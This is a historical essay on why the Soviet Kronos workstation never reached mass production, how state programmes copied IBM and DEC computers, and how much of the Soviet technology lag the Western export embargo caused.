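These chips were probably later than the one Kristall got wrong. The KA1845VM1 had 2.5-micron features rather than 3-micron ones, and more than six times as many elements as the 30,000 transistors planned for Kristall's chip. In August 1989, Kuznetsov and Tarasov were planning a parallel machine and wanted a single-chip memory controller for it, with a data cache, error detection and correction, and memory refresh. The set's memory controller, the UUP, closely matches that description. If they were still planning it then, Kiev is unlikely to have finished the set much before 1990.

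The clock rate fits too. The Kronos 2.6 executed 1.5 million instructions a second at 3 MHz, so a chip that needed the same number of clock periods per instruction would manage this at 10 MHz:

1.5 million × 10 ÷ 3 = 5 million instructions a second

The KRONOS Group had forecast that speed for the single-chip version, which suggests that the KA1845VM1 was the chip the group had in mind. The KA1845VS1 did the same job as the chip in the original contract and may have been a second attempt at that chip, although it was only about half the planned size.

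Yet Philippova, writing after IBM-compatible computers had filled the Russian market, regretted that the single-chip Kronos had never come about and said it was now too late. She worked with the group, so she would have heard if the chip had been available in quantity. The accounts fit together best if Kiev eventually made samples, perhaps good ones, but too late and too few to put into workstations. Samples alone don't show whether the plant had an acceptable yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work).

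### The ministry

Even a perfect chip would have needed a production line, and the Ministry of the Electronics Industry was responsible for those. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms of the late 1980s were supposed to let factories deal directly with customers, but several levels of the ministry still had to approve what a factory made. Officials were reluctant to change existing lines for a processor without clear demand.

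The ministry's caution was reasonable given its incentives. A ministry earned little political credit for making a small batch of a machine that outsiders had designed, but it would take the blame if production went wrong. The ministry eventually approved the Kronos, but Kristall could not start retooling before 1990, when the next round of state orders took effect.

By that time Kristall was losing interest. Kotov said of the funds he was sending to Kiev, "It's just money. It's not enough." The old system had given the factory no reason to produce the Kronos. The reforms had since made factories responsible for their own finances, and Kristall could earn hard currency by exporting simple components. A complicated processor for a few dozen Soviet customers could earn only rubles, which bought less and less.

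A more skilled factory might not have solved the problem either. The Penza plant that built the MARS-M, another START computer, had the skills that Kristall lacked, but for years its managers showed so little interest that researchers had to travel there every month to keep the work moving.

The group tried to get round the ministry by going abroad. In June 1988 the Siberian branch of the Academy and several Polish electronics enterprises founded a joint venture, POLSIB. The Poles would make monitors, printers and other equipment, and the Siberians would write software. The Kronos was one of POLSIB's first projects, but the electronics ministry refused to sell the necessary chips to Poland, a Soviet ally, so the Kronos lost another factory, this time to a Soviet export restriction. The ministry may have refused because chips were scarce at home.

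POLSIB also planned to sell MRAMOR, a newspaper typesetting workstation that had already reached small-scale production. *The MRAMOR Workstation*, an account of its development from 1980 to 1987, reports a pilot batch of forty and says that the designers had to use weak components. MRAMOR had a clear purpose and a prestigious customer in the newspaper *Pravda*, which used some of the machines, but its production too stopped at a few dozen because it could not compete with imported desktop publishing systems. Even with a working chip, the Kronos might well have failed for the same reason.

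The group's superiors also approached the authorities of the Novosibirsk region in 1988. According to Philippova, the local Communist Party leaders advised them to rename the workstation "Siberia" or "Ob", which were the names of washing machines. The group later arranged production in another region.

### The organisations that built their own

KamAZ, ELAS and the other organisations that decided to make Kronos processors for themselves avoided these obstacles. They did not need the ministry to open a new production line, because the existing design used chips that Soviet plants already made, and they had to satisfy only their own engineers.

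Large technical organisations that built their own versions of the Kronos helped improve the design but probably hurt its chances as a product. They had the money for a 100,000-ruble workstation and were its natural buyers, so each one that built its own was a lost customer. Their versions also differed too much to be combined into the single large order that might have persuaded a chip plant to retool.

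The Kronos came closest to reaching a wider market through ELAS. Kotov talked to several factories besides Kristall, including some in the United States, but only the talks with ELAS made progress. A Swedish firm was trying to set up a joint venture with the Soviet aviation ministry to make embedded control systems, the computers built into other machinery, and considered basing them on the Kronos. Control systems were a promising use because they run one program for years, so buyers do not care whether they can also run popular software. The Swedes wanted processors that met international standards, so Kotov considered giving the Kronos a second mode of operation for Unix. After the Swedes withdrew, the Novosibirsk researchers stopped working on Kronos hardware. Kotov's main explanation was that nobody could compete in hardware at Soviet industry's level of technology.

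### Orders, loans and imported computers

Kotov and others made the last attempt to sell the workstation through a company they had founded, also named Start, which paid researchers extra wages to continue developing the Kronos. Under the plan, Kristall would sell processors to the company, which would oversee the manufacture of workstations and keep the profit.

The researchers did not get their own institute, the Institute of Informatics Systems, until 1 April 1990, exactly two years after START ended. Its founders first waited several months for the law to settle. The proposal then had to pass through the Academy's Siberian branch, the Academy itself, the State Committee and two governments, while officials put off decisions because they expected the rules to change again. The delay harmed the Kronos less than it might have, because funding of about 3.5 million rubles a year continued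 for START's unfinished work. The new institute had a budget of 3.65 million rubles, including a million from the State Committee for the Kronos.

Money was therefore not the main obstacle until 1991. In 1990 the institute borrowed another 3.5 million rubles and the company another 1.5 million to get the workstation into production.

It was a bad bet. At START's wages, a 100,000-ruble workstation cost about 28 years of a researcher's pay. Even if all the tentative customers had gone through with their orders, the sales would have brought in at most 5 million rubles, barely enough to repay the loans, with nothing left for interest or parts. Kotov thought these customers were interested less in the current machine than in the improved versions they expected to follow, and would leave if those came late. He was right, and the group sold fewer than ten workstations, for under a million rubles.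 The rest stayed in a warehouse in Novosibirsk. One complete machine, with its hard drive, monitor and keyboard, survives in Britain (Science Museum Group, *Kronos 2.6 WS 32-bit workstation computer, Russian Academy of Science*).

By the end of 1991 the institute owed nearly a million rubles a year in interest, about as much as all the Kronos sales had brought in. It had lost roughly a quarter of its staff by the middle of that year, many to cooperatives and joint ventures that paid better. The company repaid its share of the loan. By then it was trading stocks and food and was heavily involved in reselling computers, over the Academy's objections.

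Imported personal computers cost about the same as a Kronos and were better value. They could also run the world's largest stock of ready-made software, whereas a Kronos ran little except what its designers and users had written. By the end, the best machines the Novosibirsk institute could get were Western personal computers with Intel's 386 processor, and the group moved its Kronos software onto Intel-based machines.

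Kristall's failure did more harm because of its timing. A chip delivered in 1987 or 1988 would have gone on sale while Western machines were still hard to get. By late 1990, COCOM had lifted its controls on most personal computers up to the 386. An earlier Kronos might have found more buyers, though probably not thousands, since it would still have lacked a standard C compiler and most of the programs that customers wanted.

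### What the embargo did directly

Many of the causes so far were Soviet ones. The embargo's direct effects on the Kronos are easier to identify than to measure.

COCOM's restrictions and high prices kept Western workstations out of the group's reach. These machines would have been very useful for laying out circuits and developing software, and the Kronos itself was too experimental to replace them. Philippova recalls that the designers wrote their own layout editor while working on the Kronos 2.6, and used it to route the connections on the processor's boards. Writing the editor took time that an engineer with a Western workstation could have spent on the processor, but nobody recorded how much.

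The restrictions also protected the Kronos, though, since free imports of Western workstations would have shrunk its market further.

The clearest direct refusal came in Utah in 1989, over the chip-design software that the Pentagon had helped pay for. It was based on an American government restriction, which may not have been a COCOM one. Good design software can catch mistakes before a factory makes the chip, so it might have saved Kristall's chip if the errors were in the design. It would have helped much less if they arose in manufacturing, and the source of the errors is unknown. Either way, the refusal came too late to explain the failure, because Kristall was by then most of the way through its four years of work on the chip.

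The embargo may have done more harm indirectly, by making it harder for Kristall to get good manufacturing equipment. This could partly explain why the plant was weak, but it cannot be the whole reason, because Angstrem finished a more complicated set of chips under the same embargo, in the same years and at the same three-micron feature size.

The BESTA helps to show that the difficulty lay in getting processors. It was the only powerful workstation that Soviet industry made in volume, and the ZIL car plant in Moscow could assemble it because the processors, Motorola 68030s, were imported. The Kronos group had a design, several willing assemblers and, until 1991, enough money, but it depended on a Soviet plant for its chip.

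The delays below overlapped, so their lengths cannot be added together.

| Delay or obstacle | Length | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Kristall produced no usable processor chip | About four years, probably 1985 to 1989 | Factory |
| Retooling had to wait for approval and new state orders | Until 1990 at the earliest, nearly two years after START ended | Ministry |
| POLSIB could not get chips for production in Poland | Permanent, from 1988 | Ministry |
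| START's successor institute waited for approval | Two years, 1988 to 1990, with little effect on the Kronos | Funding bodies and changing laws |
| Kristall turned to simple components for export | From about 1988 onwards | Factory, following new financial incentives |
| Customers dropped their orders | Permanent, from about 1991 | Market, mainly imported personal computers |
| State funding for Kronos hardware ended | Permanent, from 1991 | Funding |
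| The designers had no Western workstations | Throughout; time lost unknown | Embargo, together with price |
| The visitors to Utah could not see chip-design software | Unknown, probably short; the visit was in 1989 | Embargo, in the form of an American restriction |

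## State programmes that copied IBM and DEC computers

The largest Soviet state computer programmes copied American machines, and they had the money, factories and orders that the Kronos project lacked. The Kronos group spent years trying to persuade one second-rate chip plant to finish a processor, while the ministries' programmes had dozens of plants. The ES series (short for "Unified System" in Russian) ran the software of IBM's System/360 mainframes and their successors. At its launch in 1969, officials said the programme employed 320,000 people in six countries, including 20,000 scientists and engineers, and involved 70 plants. A second line of smaller machines followed the designs of DEC, one of whose computers had been the first host for the Kronos.

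### Why officials chose IBM

IBM announced the System/360 in 1964 and delivered the first machines in 1965. It was a range of computers of different speeds that shared one instruction set, so a customer could move to a bigger model without rewriting programs. More than thirty Soviet plants made computers, but most of the models could not run each other's programs and often could not share disk or tape units.

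In January 1967 a commission under the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn recommended IBM's architecture for a new Soviet family of computers. The stated purpose was to make IBM's existing software usable, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, whose author, Viktor Przhijalkovskiy, was the programme's chief designer from 1977 to 1990. Dorodnitsyn later told officials that the Soviet stock of software was about where the American stock had been in 1960. IBM's design was also attractive technically, because programs for its System/360 took up only a third to two-thirds of the memory that similar programs needed on the best Soviet machines, and it stored text in eight-bit units. The Soviet BESM-6 used six bits and the Minsk-32 seven, which made it awkward to exchange data with the rest of the world.

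The decision to copy the IBM 360 is officially dated to December 1969, but Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, reports that a senior Academy official leaked it about 1964. IBM announced the 360 in 1964, so the official was probably describing an intention. The choice of date affects any estimate of delay, because the first ES machines went into production in 1972, three years after the final decision and perhaps eight years after someone senior had the idea.

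### The designers' objections

In October 1967, two leading designers, Viktor Glushkov of Kiev and Bashir Rameev of Penza, wrote to the radio ministry to protest against copying the IBM 360. They argued that it meant building the computers of the 1970s to the technical standards of the early 1960s, and that it would waste what Soviet designers had learned (letter reproduced in Malinovsky, *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, 2010). Rameev had his own family of machines, the Ural-11, 14 and 16, but they were only partly compatible with one another and had a small software library.

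By 1969 Rameev was arguing for copying a British computer instead, ICL's System 4, which shared most of IBM's instruction set. An American embargo kept IBM from helping, but ICL offered full documentation, training and joint work on the next generation of computers because it wanted an ally against IBM.

The minister of the radio industry, Valery Kalmykov, called a meeting on 18 December 1969 to discuss whether to stay with IBM or switch to ICL, and Rameev took notes. Supporters of ICL warned that mastering IBM's operating system would take 2,200 person-years, or just over three years for 700 people. Dorodnitsyn thought it would take at least four years. Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the BESM-6, said the 360's architecture did not suit the fastest machines. But the chief designer, Sergei Krutovskikh, said that changing models would delay the technical documentation by at least a year and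 a half, and that the East Germans had gone too far with IBM's design to start again. Kalmykov decided to stay with IBM and ask the East Germans for more help. His deputy, Mikhail Sulim, resigned, and Rameev asked to leave the project.

Malinovsky treats the decision as a tragedy for Soviet computing. Vladimir Levin, who led the pilot project in 1967, rejects that view in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*. He says that the British, German and American systems were so alike that the choice hardly mattered, that translated IBM manuals were on sale in ordinary Soviet bookshops, and that the foreign currency for an ICL licence never became available.

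Neither account is neutral, since Malinovsky relied heavily on Rameev and Levin was defending his own project. But Levin is right that the 1969 quarrel was about which foreign system to follow. Opponents of copying had lost almost three years earlier, when, by Malinovsky's own account, only Glushkov objected. In 1969 the ministry gave up a cooperative supplier.

### Getting the copies to work

The most detailed outside assessment of the ES series, also called Ryad ("row"), is the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980). It describes copying as easier the further the work was from the hardware.

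Microcode, the lowest level of software, was the hardest to copy. IBM had written it for circuits of a particular type and speed, and the Soviet machines used different chips. The designers of the ES-1020, the first model, apparently tried to use IBM's microcode anyway. The first machines reached customers with faults in the programs that controlled their input and output channels, and a software developer had to come and rewrite those programs. After that, the designers wrote their own microcode.

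Operating systems transferred better. An East German model, the ES-1040, loaded an unmodified IBM operating system and ran application programs on it without trouble, although Hungarian engineers failed to run an IBM program on an ES-1020. But Western experts judged that the Soviet bloc took about as long to duplicate the operating systems as IBM took to write them. Copying kept the designers from choosing a bad design but saved them little work on these systems, and young programmers found the work tedious. The commands stayed in English, so some operators had to work with a dictionary.

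The ES-1050, one of the larger models, had the worst hardware problems. It used a fast type of chip that ran very hot, yet it was slower than any American computer built with such chips. Its circuit boards had twelve layers, while American designers rarely used more than four for a similar number of chips. The CIA analysts suspected that its designers had read enthusiastic Western articles about multilayer boards but hadn't learned of the later disappointment when factories found the boards hard to make. Some ES-1050s were barely usable for long periods after installation.

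East German engineers did better with the ES-1040. Its boards came close to Western quality, and it was somewhat faster than the comparable IBM 360/50, which was about eight years older. The Soviet Union imported about a hundred East German machines a year.

Some of the programme's problems came from military requirements rather than from copying. Military inspectors had control over the designs, and they required equipment to withstand at least 15g along every axis, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum. This made the machines heavier and more expensive, though the military bought no more than a fifth of them.

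Even so, the factories built far more ES machines than any earlier Soviet computer. Przhijalkovskiy, in the final part of *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, counts 16,919 Soviet and Bulgarian machines. Earlier production had reached 3,906 for the Minsk family, 454 for the BESM-6, and 325 for Rameev's Ural-11, 14 and 16 combined. Many of the ES machines ran badly, and Levin concedes in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* that their reliability "leaved much to be desired", as the translation puts it. Rameev calculated that breakdowns and repairs cost the country about 500 million rubles in 1989. That is roughly 37,000 rubles for each of the 13,613 general-purpose computers then installed, or ten years' pay for a START researcher.

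### The PDP-11 and its copies

DEC introduced the PDP-11 in 1970, a minicomputer small and cheap enough for a laboratory or a factory floor. Levin recalls that Soviet officials took little interest in minicomputers until the PDP-11 appeared. An institute under Boris Naumov then designed the SM-4, a functional duplicate of the 1973 PDP-11/40, as part of a series called SM, for "small machines". The SM-4 went into series production around 1979 and ran Soviet versions of DEC's operating systems. Engineers also used it to connect terminals to the big ES machines, which were poor at serving remote users.

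Smaller copies followed. The Elektronika-60, from Voronezh, matched the LSI-11, DEC's 1975 single-board version of the PDP-11. The DVK, an early-1980s desktop computer from Zelenograd, near Moscow, ran the same instruction set. Its first models used a Soviet single-chip processor from the 1801 series.

The 1801 duplicated only the function of DEC's processors. Its designers in Zelenograd began with their own instruction set and later adapted the chip to DEC's. They came from a computing centre whose engineers opposed *peredir*, Russian slang for copying foreign products. Malashevich, in *Микропроцессоры* ("Microprocessors", 2004), says the centre's engineers studied the best foreign machines and then designed a flexible chip set for many kinds of computer. Factories built 960 sets of one of the centre's microcomputers between 1976 and 1981.

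The electronics minister abolished the centre in the summer of 1976. Most of its nearly 1,700 staff moved to a neighbouring institute and its factory. Malashevich, who is plainly loyal to the centre, thinks the country lost its experience with highly reliable systems and that the DVK was worse as a result. He also thinks the Voronezh plants that took over much of the work on small computers never got beyond copying.

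He also illustrates the risk of copying a leading foreign company. In 1982 many Soviet specialists wanted an urgent copy of Intel's iAPX 432, a heavily advertised 32-bit processor. A special commission considered the question, which went as far as the Party's Central Committee. Intel's project collapsed before anyone reached a decision, so slow bureaucracy saved Soviet industry from copying a failed processor.

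### The VAX

In 1977 DEC introduced the VAX-11/780, a 32-bit successor to the PDP-11 that many Western engineering offices and universities adopted. It was harder to duplicate than the PDP-11. The Soviet SM-1700, a counterpart of DEC's small 1982 VAX-11/730, appeared around 1987. The East German company Robotron released the K1840, a duplicate of the VAX-11/780, in 1988, eleven years after the original.

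Both machines spread the processor over many chips, whereas DEC had put most of a VAX processor on a single chip, the MicroVAX 78032, in 1985. The Angstrem institute in Zelenograd took until 1989 to finish one Soviet response, the K1839 chip set. East German engineers in Erfurt copied the DEC chip directly as the U80701 and presented the first samples to their head of state, Erich Honecker, on 14 August 1989. The Berlin Wall opened less than three months later, too soon for the chip to become a product.

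### How engineers copy a chip

A chip is a stack of patterned layers. The lowest contain the transistors, formed in the silicon, and the upper ones contain the wires that connect them. To copy a chip, engineers dissolve the package with acid and photograph the surface through a microscope, in hundreds of overlapping pictures if necessary. They strip off the top layer with chemicals, photograph the next, and continue down to the silicon. They can then line up the photographs, trace each wire between transistors, and draw the complete circuit.

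Then the copiers have to redraw the layout, because factories differ in how thin a line they can print and how accurately they can place one layer over another. A layout that suits Intel's factory may not suit one in Kiev. The copiers adjust the dimensions, make new masks (the stencils for printing each layer) and test the result against the original.

Copying worked well for simple chips. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) concluded that most Soviet integrated circuits could be traced to a Western original. Its best example was the KR580IK80A, a modified version of Intel's 8080A processor. The Soviet makers kept "80A" in the part number.

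But photographs show only where the materials are, not how hot the furnace was, how long the wafer stayed in it, or in what order the factory did things. An early example was the Soviet 155 series, the simple logic chips that also went into the Kronos. They matched the Texas Instruments 7400 series pin for pin, and the first Soviet circuit diagrams were identical to the American ones, but later diagrams had an extra transistor. When a transistor of this type is fully switched on, it fills with electric charge and is slow to switch off again. American factories sped it up by adding traces of gold to exactly the right part of the chip. The CIA's analysts thought that Soviet factories probably could not place the gold so precisely, and that the designers had added a transistor to get the speed back. They allowed that the designers might instead have followed another American firm's circuit.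 If the first explanation is right, the engineers had the complete drawing but still had to change the circuit because they could not reproduce one manufacturing step.

As features shrink, a chip becomes harder to trace and to image. The 8080 had about 6,000 transistors, and the MicroVAX chip had about 125,000. Tracing twenty times as many transistors takes more people or better software, and one wrong connection can ruin the chip. Visible light has a wavelength of about half a micron, so copiers need an electron microscope to resolve features much smaller than that.

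Manufacturing gets harder still, because larger chips are less forgiving of dirt and small errors. A simple formula for yield assumes that fatal defects fall at random on the wafer:

yield = e^(−chip area × defects per unit area)

Suppose the original factory has one fatal defect per square centimetre and the copier has five. These numbers are only for illustration.

| Chip area | Yield at the original factory | Yield at the copier's factory |
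|---|---|---|
| 0.2 square centimetres | 82% | 37% |
| 0.8 square centimetres | 45% | 2% |

A copier can make the small chip profitably but has almost no chance with the large one, even with a perfect copy of the design. The Office of the Secretary of Defense made a similar prediction in 1985. It expected the gap in microelectronics to widen because copiers would have to track hundreds of thousands of connections and master complex processing steps.

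The same Pentagon paper says that the overall Western lead in microelectronics had narrowed from ten to twelve years in the mid-1970s to four to six. It credits this mainly to Western manufacturing equipment, of which Soviet buyers had acquired more than 2,500 major pieces. The Pentagon was arguing for tighter controls, so it had a reason to stress how much the Soviets had gained from leaks. Still, the lead could have narrowed even as each new generation of chips became harder to copy, because imported tools could bring a factory closer to the West for a while.

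### How the originals reached the Soviet bloc

The CIA judged that the ES designers learned more from documents than from machines. IBM published a great deal, and Soviet institutes that legally owned IBM computers could take part in SHARE, the user group that exchanged programs. Soviet programmers also used an IBM machine in East Germany from 1970, and in 1971 the programme's main institute in Moscow started up a licensed, second-hand System/360.

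Intelligence services supplied what the copying programmes lacked. The Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet weapons development, collected requests from the ministries and passed them to the KGB and other agencies with a price limit attached. According to the Pentagon paper, the radio ministry asked in the mid-1970s for technical documents on several models of the IBM 370 and data on its operating system, none of it older than 1974. The commission assigned this request to the KGB.

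The best-known smuggling cases involved the VAX. Richard Mueller, a West German businessman, had been supplying the Soviet Union with electronics for more than a decade. In 1981 the American government put him on a list of forbidden customers. Time magazine reported that between then and 1983 he still bought two new VAX-11/780s from DEC's West German subsidiary through Deutsche Integrated Time, a company he controlled. The machines disappeared. American officials assumed that they had gone to the Soviet Union but could not prove it.

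Investigators also linked Mueller to a larger consignment, which DEC had delivered to South Africa. From there it travelled north by sea. In November 1983 West German customs officers seized part of it, and Swedish police and customs watched four more crates in the port of Helsingborg. Press' *Computer probe* (1983) repeated a claim that the equipment was one of the world's most militarily sensitive computers and could guide nuclear missiles. The claim was dramatic for a general-purpose machine whose basic design was six years old, though a weapons designer would have found it useful.

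The Pentagon got the computers seized in West Germany, swapped them with the US Air Force for an old IBM 4341, and used the IBM to track export licences. A sign in the computer room dedicated the centre to the KGB, "which funded this project", Tech Monitor reported.

Smuggling of VAX computers continued after East Germany and the Soviet Union had made their own duplicates. In December 1988, American customs officers arrested a man in Miami who had allegedly tried to ship a VAX 8800, priced at $1.1 million, to Bulgaria, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). A buyer who still wanted a smuggled original probably wanted to use it rather than study it, and needed a faster or more reliable machine than the duplicates.

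### How far behind the copies were

Unless noted otherwise, the table gives the lag from the first Western deliveries to the first series production of the copy. The dates for the ES mainframes after the first model come from Rameev's comparison, printed in Malinovsky, and the ES production totals come from Przhijalkovskiy. The number of DEC copies built is much less certain. Factories built tens of thousands of SM computers, but that total includes some types that were not based on DEC designs.

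| Original | Copy | Lag in years | Number built | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM System/360, small models (1965) | ES-1020 (1972) | 7 | 755 | Faulty microcode in the first machines |
| IBM 360/50 (1965) | ES-1022 (1974) | 9 | 3,828 | Corrected mistakes in the ES-1020 |
| IBM 370/138 (1976) | ES-1035 (1977) | 1 | 2,138 | First shipped without virtual memory |
| IBM 370/148 (1977) | ES-1036 (1983) | 6 | 2,073 | Bulky; its 1989 successor used a fifth of the power |
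| IBM PC (1981) | ES-1840 (1986) | 5 | 7,461, or 115,780 with later models | Less reliable than imports |
| DEC PDP-11/40 (1973) | SM-4 (about 1979) | 6 | Thousands | Ran adapted DEC software |
| DEC LSI-11 (1975) | Elektronika-60 (about 1978) | 3 | Thousands | Ran LSI-11 software |
| DEC LSI-11 (1975) | DVK (about 1982) | 7 | Tens of thousands | Reliability problems |
| DEC VAX-11/780 (1977) | Robotron K1840 (1988) | 11 | No firm count | Ran VAX software |
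| DEC VAX-11/730 (1982) | SM-1700 (about 1987) | 5 | No firm count | Ran VAX software |
| DEC VAX instruction set (1977) | K1839 chip set (1989) | 12, to the end of development | No firm count | Working 32-bit set |
| DEC MicroVAX 78032 chip (1985) | U80701 (1989) | 4, to first samples | Samples | Never became a product |

The ES-1035's one-year lag is the least trustworthy figure here. Rameev matched machines by nominal speed alone, and the IBM 370/138 was a late, modest update of an older model. Virtual memory, which lets a program use disk space as if it were main memory, is a better test. IBM brought it to the 370 line in 1972, and the Soviet machines shipped in late 1979 still lacked it. The date of first production is also a poor guide to when customers got their computers. Factories had built only 105 of the eventual 2,138 ES-1035s by the end of 1980.

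Rameev's comparison covers ten pairs of machines. The average lag, weighted by the number of each Soviet model still installed in January 1989, is 5.3 years. The actual lag was probably longer, perhaps six or seven years, for the reasons just given.

That is the gap between new models. Users were further behind because they kept their machines for so long. Rameev estimated that half of the general-purpose computers in the Soviet Union in January 1989 were equivalent to Western models from 1971 or earlier.

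Output of personal computers also fell well short of plan. In 1986 the government ordered three ministries to begin producing about a million IBM-compatible machines as soon as possible. Production of the ES personal computers, which the radio ministry's Minsk institute designed, totalled 115,780 when it stopped in 1997.

### A workstation around an imported chip

The BESTA workstation avoided most of this by using an imported processor, Motorola's 68030, so nobody had to photograph the chip, redraw it or find a Soviet factory able to make it. The 68030, a 32-bit design from 1987, also already had compilers and could run Unix.

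Any BESTA built with this chip before the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991 came less than five years after the processor. That lag is no shorter than that of the best copies. But the VAX duplicates of the same years followed designs from 1977 and 1982, so the BESTA's makers were using a considerably newer processor. They also worked with an assembly line at a car plant instead of a ministry's chip factories. They depended on a foreign supplier for the most important component, which was tolerable as long as the chips kept arriving.

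### Whether copying fixed the lag

The historian Chris Miller argues in *Chip War* (2022) that the Soviet strategy of copying guaranteed backwardness. A copier can't start until the original exists, so there is a minimum delay:

lag = time to obtain the original + time to work out how it functions + time to get the copy into production

Working harder can shorten each stage of copying but can't eliminate the delay. By the time the copy is on sale, the original's maker is selling the next model, and the copier has to start again. The copier's best engineers also spend their time working out other people's design decisions, so they get little practice in making their own.

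In 1980, CIA analysts estimated that the bloc had been about seven years behind the West in general-purpose computers in the mid-1970s. They forecast that the gap would grow to some fifteen years by the late 1980s, when the bloc would be using machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. The ES countries had invested so much in IBM's architecture that they could not easily leave it. IBM was also moving parts of its operating system into microcode, which it kept secret, so each generation would be harder to copy.

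Going by Rameev's figures, the forecast was roughly right about the computers in use. It was too pessimistic about new models, at least until the middle of the decade, when the ES series did fall behind. By 1984 IBM's largest machines used gate arrays, chips with a standard grid of transistors that could be wired to a customer's design. The first ES machine with experimental chips of this kind, the ES-1087, appeared in 1988. A state commission recommended it for series production, but the Penza factory refused to make it, citing a lack of money and equipment. Half of the previous ES programme had already failed for lack of suitable chips.

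This last episode weakens the argument that copying itself was to blame. Przhijalkovskiy notes that the American company Amdahl and the Japanese firms Fujitsu and Hitachi were also using such chips by 1984. All three built mainframes that ran IBM's software, so they were as committed to IBM's instruction set as the Soviets were. They kept up with IBM because they could design their own fast circuits and get them made.

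So the minimum delay in Miller's argument applies much more to circuits than to instruction sets. A company that adopts a published instruction set can design better hardware to run it, whereas one that copies a chip from photographs gets an outdated design, which it can make only if its factory is good enough. Soviet industry did both, often in the same computer, which makes their effects easy to confuse. The loss of design talent is a more serious objection to the ES decision. The abolition of the centre in Zelenograd gives that objection some support, though it happened as part of a ministry reorganisation.

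Defenders of the programme also argue that it gave people computers they could use. The ES series outsold the whole Minsk family by more than four to one and came with operating systems, compilers and a large library of programs. Users kept running that software after the factories closed. About 5,000 ES machines were still in use in 1999, by one estimate, and some 1,500 users had replaced theirs with second-hand IBM 4381s, partly to keep using programs they had written. The Kronos workstation, which had a more original processor but almost no inherited software, sold fewer than ten units.

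Rameev's alternative might have kept more of the country's designers working on their own ideas. But it would still have needed chips from the same factories, and someone to write its software in a country that, by Dorodnitsyn's estimate, was already nine years behind in software.

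## How much of the Soviet lag the embargo caused

Soviet copies of American computers usually appeared five to seven years after the originals, and Soviet factories' trouble making chips explains much of that gap. But the best chipmaking tools were Western and restricted by COCOM, so the embargo may have caused some of the lag that seems due to Soviet failings. Several people have tried to assess how much, but few gave a number, and many were American officials with a policy to defend or attack.

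### The estimates

In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work, said that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years, according to Lind and Mastanduno. He was judging his own work, and even he credited the controls with only part of a fairly short lead.

The economist Philip Hanson was more cautious in his 1981 book on Soviet trade and technology. He concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped to delay Soviet progress. His conclusion does not cover the computers in offices and laboratories.

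In April 1982 the CIA published *Soviet Acquisition of Western Technology*, which the Congressional Research Service reprinted a month later in *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982). The report described what had got past the embargo but did not measure the embargo's effect. It said that ten years of legal and illegal purchases had let the Soviet Union build a military microelectronics industry "in a short time". The CIA's analysts wanted tighter controls. Their argument assumes that controls mattered when they blocked purchases, since otherwise the leaks would have done no harm.

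The closest thing to a measurement of the embargo's effect is a CIA paper from December 1986, which the economist James Noren summarises in a CIA history of the agency's work on the Soviet economy. CIA analysts estimated the Soviet lag in advanced integrated circuits at eight to nine years, and thought it might have been 18 to 19 years without Western help. Merton writes in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* that the analysts considered export controls only "possibly" a factor in the lag and blamed Soviet production and management more.

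The most sceptical assessment is a much later one from Stanford's Hoover Institution. In *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023) report that even studies designed to find an effect on Soviet technology found no substantial evidence of a significant one. They think the technology lagged mainly because of Soviet organisation. The embargo's effect is hard to detect, however, so failing to find it is only limited evidence that it was small.

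The analysts did not even agree on how far behind the Soviet Union was. The table includes a 1983 intelligence estimate, released in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*.

| Source | Date the figure refers to | Field | Western lead in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | Mid-1970s | Microelectronics | 10 to 12 |
| Mountain | 1978 | Electronics | 2 to 5 |
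| 1983 intelligence estimate | 1983 | Technology for future military systems | About 5 |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | 1985 | Microelectronics | 4 to 6 |
| CIA | 1986 | Advanced integrated circuits | 8 to 9 |

Some of the disagreement is about definitions, since a laboratory sample, a mass-produced chip and a chip inside a missile can all have different lags. But if analysts can't agree whether the lead was five years or nine, they are unlikely to detect an embargo effect of two or three years.

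### Ten years gained from the leaks

It would be easy to misread the ten-year difference in the 1986 paper as the effect of the embargo. It is the effect of the holes in the embargo:

gain from Western equipment = 18 or 19 years − 8 or 9 years = about 10 years

delay from controls = 8 or 9 years − lag with free trade

The analysts compared the actual Soviet Union with a hypothetical one that got no Western equipment. To measure the delay caused by the controls, they would have had to compare the actual Soviet Union with one that could buy whatever it could afford, and they gave no figure for that.

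Soviet chipmakers would not have overtaken the West even under free trade, so controls cannot have caused more than the full eight or nine years of lag that the analysts estimated. If Soviet management was mostly to blame, as they thought, controls caused less than half of the lag, or about four years at most. Mountain's figure would give a similar maximum.

Soviet industry also appears to have made good use of at least some of the Western equipment it acquired. According to the paper, Western equipment had "radically advanced the quality and quantity" of chip production and could meet about a third of the industry's need for critical equipment.

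This is somewhat at odds with Noren's best-known remark, that the CIA was "consistently bearish" about embargoes. Merton quotes it as a judgement on export controls, but Noren's main examples are general trade sanctions and restrictions involving grain and a gas pipeline. CIA analysts doubted that other countries would join an embargo, and expected the Soviet bloc to adjust if they did. In 1961 they estimated that a joint embargo by NATO and Japan would deny the bloc about $4 billion of goods, but would hurt mainly for the first six months, until the bloc found other suppliers. When the United States restricted grain sales in 1980, other exporters sold the Soviet Union more grain than Washington had expected.

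Only a few countries made good chip-making machines, whereas grain is much the same wherever it comes from. The CIA usually judged that imported technology was too small a share of Soviet investment to matter much, and that the planning system was slow to spread it. Microelectronics was an exception because the industry was small enough for a few thousand machines to transform it.

### The missing comparison

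COCOM began work before Soviet factories were making computers in series, so no pre-embargo period can serve as a baseline. No country makes a good comparison either, because the large planned economies were all under COCOM controls and the advanced market economies were not. The effects of planning are therefore hard to separate from those of the embargo.

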